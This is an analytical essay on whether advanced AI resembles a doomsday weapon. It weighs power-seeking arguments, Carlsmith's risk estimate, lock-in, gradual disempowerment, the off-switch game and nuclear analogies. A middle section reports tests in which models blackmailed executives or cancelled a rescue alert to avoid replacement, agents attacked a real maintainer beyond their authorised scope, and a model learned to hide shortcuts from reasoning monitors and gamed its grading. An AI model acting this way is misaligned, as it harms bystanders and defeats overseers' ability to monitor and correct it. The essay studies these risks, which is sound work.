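Developers choose an AI's goals deliberately, not at random. If the designers of the small case give shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent will shut down, regardless of what it would have done under the other 18 shuffles. Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought this might still be hard.

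In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he also rates blackmail and murder, far more ways of reassigning the numbers would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to be one.

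He also shows that the theorem's result depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a network of 97 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, and the rest of the world has three states, random rewards will favour Dreamland 97% of the time. Hardly anyone would rely on this to contain a dangerous AI. The objection that a sophisticated agent would see all 97 states as much the same also undermines the original argument, which counted outcomes in the same way.

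The goal that a trained system ends up with can also differ from the reward that developers used in training. A reward is a signal that adjusts the network, and a network can learn to do things that earned reward without aiming at reward itself. Turner's paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, according to a footnote in the version reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. The same footnote describes the assumption as roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded for winning, and false in others. Turner later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had accepted the idea that training produces reward maximisers.

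Turner and Tadepalli later addressed part of the problem by showing that similar tendencies appear even in agents that are not optimal, as long as their decision-making is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its target can redirect its behaviour. This brings the mathematics closer to real AI, which is never perfectly optimal. But the result still describes what happens under most possible targets, and the ones developers choose may be exceptions.

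A better defence of premise 3 assumes only that an AI's goals are slightly wrong, not that they are random. The agent in Section 1 that went to the coin's old spot had such a goal. In an example that Thorstad cites, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

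Thorstad replies that the real examples come from very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. When he gave Russell's cancer problem to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answers the old worry that a machine would take every instruction literally well. But a system can answer an ethical question correctly and then act differently when it has a task to finish, as the British government's testers found in 2026.

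### Whether power is worth its cost

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He could do more with a billion dollars, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. The same applies to an AI asked to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, because taking over the world first would only delay the delivery.

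Gallow then grants Bostrom's assumption that an AI's desires are random and works out what a perfectly rational agent would do. In a single decision between two acts, with no further choices to come, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. But he finds that the agent will tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires and keep more choices open for later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

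The small case shows how Gallow's results fit with Turner's, because the agent's whole advantage there comes from being able to choose later. If the agent goes through the door and chooses the room itself, it gets the best of three rewards, which beats shutdown three times in four. If somebody else picks the room at random, the door is worth only the average of the three, which beats shutdown half the time when the distribution of rewards is symmetric.

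Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept Gallow's result about pairs of acts and still expect power-seeking. Suppose an agent has ten possible long-term plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with acquiring money. There is then a 90% chance that the best plan begins with acquiring money, even though neither plan in any pair is favored over the other. The actual proportion of plans that begin this way depends on the agent's goals and circumstances. Gallow thinks questions like this need more careful empirical work and less speculation.

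Premise 3 requires an AI to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad's main objection is that an AI could want power less than that. He likes being paid every month, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating every rival, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

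Scruples restrain ordinary humans, but an AI will have them only if its training provides them. Some people have also been willing to kill many others for power. Thorstad's comparison shows that a desire for power alone is not enough to predict a takeover, but for these reasons it doesn't show that a trained AI would be restrained.

Whether a system would use that power depends largely on what kind of goal it has. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* observes that a system that always maximises a single measure has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. But companies and training may favour a quite different kind of goal-directedness. In Gallow's example, an assistant that delivers the milk and then stops has little use for power. A system that runs a company for ten years and is told to maximise its profits has much more use for power, and more time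 to make up for the effort of getting it. That example therefore becomes less reassuring as developers build agents for longer and more open-ended projects.

### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to quantify the whole misalignment argument. Joe Carlsmith considers systems that make plans, understand what power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and sets a deadline of 2070.

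| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
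| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His total was about 5%, but in May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system with no tendency to seek power, but thought it might not be so hard to build one that never sought power in practice, since training could penalise any power-seeking that people noticed. He also expected smaller incidents to give people some warning. He thought people would have a better than even chance of preventing total disempowerment even after a disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

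The middle steps of his argument mainly concern whether a system would use its power. Assuming that people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so, he put the chance of serious misaligned power-seeking at 40% × 65%, or 26%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10%. That is a terrible risk, but much lower than the risk from a device that is certain to kill everyone once it goes off. His figures cover every such system in the world until 2070, so the risk from any single one is not given, but they leave out misuse and disasters that involve no power-seeking.

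Multiplying a chain of probabilities can produce too low an estimate. People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and the effect compounds over several steps. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% when the evidence supports 98% ends up with 53% instead of 89%. People may also forget to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety efforts would have failed badly, and the next premise should look more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false. For example, a company might use a dangerous system that didn't look attractive.

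The total can also be too high. Someone who gives each premise 60% when the evidence supports 50% gets 4.7% instead of 1.6%, which is nearly three times as high. Combining several steps into one doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith adds two reasons to distrust his own judgement: detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

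### How models have behaved in tests

Carlsmith had little evidence from real systems in 2021, and there is now much more. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces. They gave each model an ordinary business goal and access to company email. In the story, the company was about to replace the model or was changing direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. The model also came across information it could use to blackmail an executive. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models hardly ever misbehaved.

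A more extreme scenario in the same study is the closest of these tests to premise 3. An executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. The researchers made the situation highly artificial and deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. They knew of no such behaviour in real use. Some evidence suggests that the models were not just playing along with an obvious story. In the study's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test.

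In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test measured how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that the agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm.

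*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour. If each case came from a different run, that is about one run in six. AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the models would do this in normal use. But nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders. *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026) summarises a statement in which AISI said that harm can arise when agents exceed their authorised scope, as well as when people deliberately misuse them.

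*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, replayed the situation with changes. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's sensible answers, since Mythos 5 could also give the right answer and attacked anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their training may have improved their behaviour, or they may behave better when they recognise a test, and the lower attack rate alone can't show which.

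Google reported a different difficulty that month in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. During one training run, Google accidentally penalised the model for taking shortcuts in this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training against visible signs of bad behaviour can therefore teach a model to hide them, which weakens Carlsmith's hope that penalising visible power-seeking would help a lot. Google also reported that the finished Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

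None of these tests found a model whose goal was to kill people. The agents in the AISI incident were trying to succeed at a cyber task, and the harm they attempted was a means to that end. But Premise 3 does not require a murderous goal. The superintelligence in Russell's cancer example has an admirable goal, and the models that cancelled the emergency alert were protecting an ordinary business goal. The tests are strong evidence that trained systems sometimes pursue a task at the expense of people they were never told to harm, even when they can explain why it is wrong. They are much weaker evidence that a system would do the same to everyone on Earth. Inventing a few online identities is far less serious, and a model willing to deceive one stranger might still refuse to take part in mass murder.

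The more often harmless models fail a safety test, the less a failure should change anyone's mind about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would seize power if it could. If 90% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones fail the test, a failure raises that probability only to about 17%. A pass lowers it to about 2%, unless dangerous models can tell they are being tested and pass as often as harmless ones, in which case it stays at 10%.

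## Whether the result, or the danger, would be permanent

Premise 4 is that nobody could undo the result. People who call advanced AI a permanent doomsday weapon sometimes mean this, and sometimes mean that the threat of catastrophe will never go away once people know how to build such a system. An irreversible catastrophe would only have to happen once. The threat could last forever without leading to one, and how bad it is depends on the size of the risk each year and whether that risk shrinks.

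The outcome of Kahn's Doomsday Machine would be permanent by design, because nobody would survive to reverse it. The danger would last only as long as the machine, and its owners could disconnect the computer, dig up the bombs and take them apart. People would still know how to build another, but that would take about $10 billion and extensive excavation. With AI, the danger could be permanent even if the outcome was not. Many of the outcomes people fear would leave survivors who might recover, but the system is a file, and anyone with a copy can make more.

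### Outcomes that leave survivors

Extinction is permanent, but other outcomes may not be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count the collapse of civilisation as irreversible only if humanity can no longer preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, which need not look like today's. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term future and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet that definition. If a country let AI run its tax office and courts, but parliament could still cancel the contracts and hire human officials, the arrangement would be reversible.

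*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. In a "bounded" loss of control, an AI does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps only with great sacrifice. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, and the paper's example is extinction. The paper also finds that official definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that a loss of control is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. A forecast that people will "lose control" of AI therefore doesn't always support premise 4. Even if people see no clear path to regaining control, they might find one later.

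### How an AI could preserve a regime

Human regimes decay because officials reinterpret the founders' aims, successors want different things and rulers die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, but the country held free elections less than two years after he died. The essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* calls death a natural brake on entrenched power.

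In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of decay and make lock-in possible, a state of affairs that the people living in it can no longer change. A regime would first store a detailed digital record of its goals, which it could copy without loss. It would then build AI systems to pursue those goals and work out how to apply them to new situations. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The regime could also check its AI systems against the original record and reset any that had drifted.

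Simple arithmetic shows why copying makes such a difference. If an institution passes on 95% of its founders' aims to each generation, only about 36% survive after 20 generations, or roughly 500 years. Suppose instead that a regime keeps three digital copies of its goals, compares them every day and corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each day, and the failures are independent, the chance of two copies failing on the same day is about three in a trillion. Over a million years, that adds up to about 0.1%. With five copies, the million-year risk would be about four in a billion.

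Real failures might not be independent, because one faulty update could corrupt every copy. Preserving a text also doesn't determine what it means. Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, so consulting both men's ghosts would not always settle a question. But a regime could choose one ghost to follow, or give the AI a rule for resolving disagreements.

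Keeping power would be harder for such an institution than keeping its memory intact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue only that this is feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it. A regime that controlled only one country could still lose a war. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several long-lived AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight or reach a bargain that preserved parts of each, and either way no single founder's plan would be sure to survive intact.

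The essay gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years. If the explosion leads to explosive technological progress, Forethought expects that many new ways to make power last will appear in quick succession. That would leave little time for rivals to form or for the public to object.

Lock-in by a human regime also requires AI that reliably does what the regime wants, so it belongs to the misuse route. A misaligned AI could preserve its own goals the same way. In either case, people would have the best chance of preventing lock-in while human soldiers and officials could still refuse orders.

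Premise 4 requires lock-in that even a determined government could not reverse. Historians of technology often use "lock-in" in a weaker sense. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks. Changing the tracks now would be enormously expensive, but a determined government could do it.

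### Losing control slowly

People could also lose power without any AI or dictator seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to defend them. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on people will be outcompeted by those that don't. People might still vote and shop, but their votes and purchases would have less effect once nobody powerful depended on them.

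Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, could shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for income, but the government would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI-made media would gain more control over what they read.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment would have effects close to those of a doomsday weapon.

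Oil states provide some evidence, because their rulers can raise money without taxing citizens heavily. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. Its claim that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty is wrong. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country whose citizens have little political power but receive many benefits from the state, so the comparison supports the prediction of relative disempowerment better than that of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to act early.

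*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with a slow, accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fake videos make public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society partly recovers but becomes more fragile overall.

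Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 in each crisis and regains 7 before the next one. After 20 crises it has 40 points left. If it regained all 10 each time, repeated crises would not weaken it. On this route, people don't need to prevent every disruption so long as they repair the damage fast enough. They would also have plenty of warning, whereas gradual disempowerment could be harder to notice because the economy might be booming and crime falling.

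Jedlička objects that both accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People organise when they lose their jobs or autonomy. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over technology companies. Jedlička therefore expects the paths to branch, and some to reverse.

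The machine-breakers' example is not very reassuring, since Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. The differences between countries are a better reason for doubt, because disempowerment would have to reach every major country to be global and permanent. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries which held back would fall behind. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 3% a year while the other grew by 10%, the first would be about a quarter the size of the second after 20 years. But if keeping people in charge slowed growth by much less than that, a country that did so could survive and others could copy it.

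Nobody knows where the point of no return lies on the slow routes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would have good reason to choose it over using AI. Rebuilding might still be possible beyond that threshold. The paper leaves the threshold's location as a research question.

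*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how people lose skills they delegate to AI. In the model, a society that has fully delegated a capability and then loses the AI cannot recover the capability through policy alone. Perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable, because they never get practice. In one case with highly capable AI, doing 20% of tasks without it (one day in a five-day week) preserves 92% more capability than the model's baseline. The paper compares full delegation to the history of *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes. Unlike the bacterium, people can recover what they lost by relearning a skill from books and recordings, if they have kept them and have enough time.

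| Route | When people could still reverse it | What would prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI takeover | Before the AI has computers that nobody can switch off | Secure computers, then robots that replace human workers |
| Lock-in by a regime | While soldiers and officials can refuse orders | AI-run forces and no strong rivals abroad |
| Gradual disempowerment | While employers and governments still need people | Competition from those that don't, and lost skills |
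| Accumulating crises | While society can still repair the damage | Damage that builds up faster than repairs |

Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene in gradual disempowerment, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to get around it.

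### Model weights that nobody can recall

A company that offers a model over the internet can withdraw it within minutes. Once the company or a thief publishes the model's weights, the company can no longer withdraw it, because anyone can download the file and run it on their own computers. Websites can delete their copies, but nobody knows how many others exist. If a million people had the file and the authorities deleted 99.9% of the copies, a thousand would remain. Even a single copy could become a million again after 20 doublings.

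Developers who publish a model's weights also give up control over its safeguards. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, removing safeguards takes little expertise or money, and thousands of versions without them are already available on Hugging Face. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that models with published weights were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persisted and developers kept publishing, a model that nobody could recall would appear less than a year after the first model with a similar dangerous ability. This depends partly on developers, who could still decide to stop publishing.

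A model file that nobody can recall does not necessarily stay equally dangerous. It needs computers to run on, and defences can improve while the file stays the same. Even if a model is very good at breaking into today's software, people might have fixed most of the flaws it can exploit ten years from now. Biological weaknesses are harder to fix, because people can't update their immune systems as quickly as their software.

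Deleting every copy of a dangerous model wouldn't end the danger, because developers would still know how to train another, probably more cheaply. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1 million ten years later. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that AI models spread cheaply once their weights are available, but also that past disruptive technologies eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. If AI follows that pattern, the danger could become very small even if it never disappeared.

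### What a yearly risk adds up to

If the chance of catastrophe is r every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − r)^n

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 60%, and the chance of surviving 100 years is about 37%. Over a long enough period, catastrophe becomes almost certain, which is the best argument for treating a permanent danger as nearly equivalent to a permanent outcome.

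But the argument fails if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade. The yearly risks add up to about 10 percentage points in the first decade, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on, so their total never exceeds 20. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 82%, the same as the chance of surviving a Doomsday Machine that has a 1% risk of going off each year and that its owners dismantle after 20 years.

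The chance of surviving for ever depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the risk halved every five years instead, that chance would be about 90%, and if it halved every 20 years, about 67%. The risk could also grow as systems became more powerful and more people had them. If it started at 1% a year and doubled every decade, the chance of surviving 30 years would be about 49%. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real yearly risk.

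A risk that makes catastrophe certain in the end may not matter much in practice. If the risk were 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on, the chance of surviving forever would be zero, but the chance of surviving a million years would be about 87%.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They think such a society is highly unlikely to avoid a threat for ever, because even well-aligned systems sometimes malfunction. Their conclusion follows if the yearly chance of a serious malfunction stays above some fixed level, but not if safeguards improve quickly enough. They recommend keeping the vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through emergency plans, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. People would have to maintain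 these measures for as long as such systems existed.

### The off-switch argument

People can prevent many disasters from becoming permanent if they can switch the AI off in time. The usual worry is that the system would resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes conditions under which a rational system would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled. The system would have to aim to do what is good for a human, be unsure what that is, and treat the human's decision about whether to switch it off as evidence of what is good.

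In their game, a robot is considering an act with an unknown value to the human, U. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide. A well-informed, rational human will allow the act if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. The expected values of the three choices are:

- Act immediately: the average of U
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the human decide: the average of U or 0, whichever is larger

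Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the act is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the human decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will stop the act if it is harmful.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U or 0, so letting a rational human decide is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

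Humans make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. If the human in the numerical example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, letting the human decide is worth 6 − 14e. The robot will still do so unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time. A more confident robot tolerates far less error:

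| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of letting a perfect human decide | Highest human error rate the robot will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is certain the act is good gains nothing by asking, and has a reason to disable the switch if there is any chance that the human will err. That is dangerous if the robot is wrong about what people want. It could be certain that an act is worth +10 when the true value is −20, and it would then conclude that a human who tried to stop it was making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might also disable the switch temporarily, find out what people want in some other way, and then decide for itself.

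Designers could make the robot less confident, but a robot that is too unsure of what people want can't choose useful acts to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem was worse when the robot had more options. A company competing to sell the most capable assistant would therefore have a reason to make its system more confident than is safe.

The argument also holds only if the robot is trying to benefit the human. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would learn nothing useful about the number of grains from a human's wish to switch it off. The off-switch game therefore shows developers one way to make a system easier to correct, if they can give it the right kind of goal, but it doesn't predict that the systems they train will have such a goal.

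A system that never resisted could still be hard to switch off if people depended on it too heavily. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* imagines company heads and military commanders handing more and more decisions to AI because their rivals are doing the same. Eventually, it argues, people could no more turn off the AI systems than turn off the internet or capitalism. Governments have turned off the internet within their own borders, as Egypt's did for five days in 2011. But Egypt didn't need any other country's agreement, and it could turn the internet back on when the disruption became too great. A country that switched off its AI for good would have to live with the disruption indefinitely, and would still face the danger from other countries' AI.

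## Where the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons holds and fails

People who compare AI to a weapon usually mean the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but thinks the nuclear analogy has become dominant. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

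Nuclear weapons are not doomsday weapons, since even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons therefore doesn't always count against the claim that AI is a doomsday weapon, and may even support it. An AI that could act without orders, for example, would be more like Kahn's Doomsday Machine than like a warhead that somebody has to launch.

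### Hatz's review of 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the wider web for works in English, and kept 43 that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, or that made no recommendations. The 43 works cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

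Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly agree on the similarities. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to rival powers, and could do harm on a global scale. These writers also agree on many of the differences. AI is software, it is advancing faster than nuclear technology did, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. There is also less agreement about the danger from AI than there was about the danger from the bomb after 1945.

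Hatz concludes that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can be useful even though the two technologies are not very similar. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concluded that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project. He therefore advises against leaving safety research until just before somebody builds powerful AI. Others cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but governments took it seriously, which makes equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss.

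This is a good defence of using the analogy to draw policy lessons, but it doesn't show that AI is equivalent to a nuclear weapon, and Hatz doesn't claim that it does. Ord's lesson about spies would apply just as well to a secret project to build a better jet engine. The number of works drawing lessons from nuclear history isn't evidence of equivalence either, because most people who write them already think that history has lessons to offer. Deciding whether AI is like a doomsday weapon requires comparing their features.

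### Fissile material and chips

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a country could make a bomb from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or from 8 kilograms of plutonium. Advanced AI also depends on a physical input, specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider this the one fortunate similarity for anyone hoping to control both. Few states can enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

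Parts of the chip industry are even more concentrated than that. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Supporters of chip controls argue that governments could use these bottlenecks to decide who can train powerful AI, much as they restrict uranium and plutonium.

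AI Frontiers replies that nothing in AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China despite American export controls. Chinese companies may also learn to make comparable chips.

Better training methods weaken chip controls too, because they reduce the number of chips a given system requires. Suppose export controls limit a country to a tenth of the chips it needs to train a particular system, and new methods halve the requirement every year. After a little over three years, the country has enough. Bomb designers can also reduce the material they use, but an explosive chain reaction physically requires a minimum amount.

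The leading developers will have more capable systems by then, which is reassuring to a government that wants to stay ahead. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about extinction, because a system that can overcome the defences of the time could kill everyone even if better systems exist.

Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of advanced AI, but they are unlikely to prevent it permanently. This makes AI harder to contain than nuclear weapons, but no more like Kahn's machine, whose deadliness would not have depended on how many countries could build it. The better comparison is with Bostrom's black ball, particularly his easily made nuclear bomb.

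### Detection and testing

Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests was about how many inspections each country would allow on its territory each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. Inspections mattered because instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that summer banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but allowed them underground.

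A large AI training run is hard to hide completely, even though it doesn't shake the ground the way a nuclear test does and chips are not radioactive. A site with 100,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's view that inspectors could check an AI treaty about as well as they have checked nuclear ones if they focus on the chips and develop their methods early enough.

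Baker's approach would work best for training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and somebody could carry a copy across a border on a hard drive. Moving a nuclear programme means moving reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists, which Klyman and Piliero think intelligence agencies would notice fairly easily. Kahn's machine would have been easier still to detect, since its owners would have had to announce it to deter anyone. AI is harder to detect than a nuclear arsenal, which makes it less like the Doomsday Machine but also makes a catastrophe harder to prevent.

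Nuclear powers have set off more than 2,000 test explosions, so their engineers know very well what a single warhead does, but they have never been able to test a nuclear war. These countries had been testing bombs for almost forty years before anyone published a paper on nuclear winter. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford University, argues that AI is less like the launch of nuclear weapons than like nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways.

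Similarly, AI developers can test separate abilities but not the catastrophe itself. In this respect, advanced AI is more like the Doomsday Machine or a whole nuclear arsenal than a single bomb.

AI tests can cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents under test had attacked real targets. Nuclear tests have injured bystanders too, as when fallout from Castle Bravo reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But an AI system that escapes from a test is still running afterwards, unlike a bomb, which the test destroys.

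### Governments and companies

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, and nine governments own all that exist today. AI is mostly a private business. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach, and hold most of the knowledge about what new models can do.

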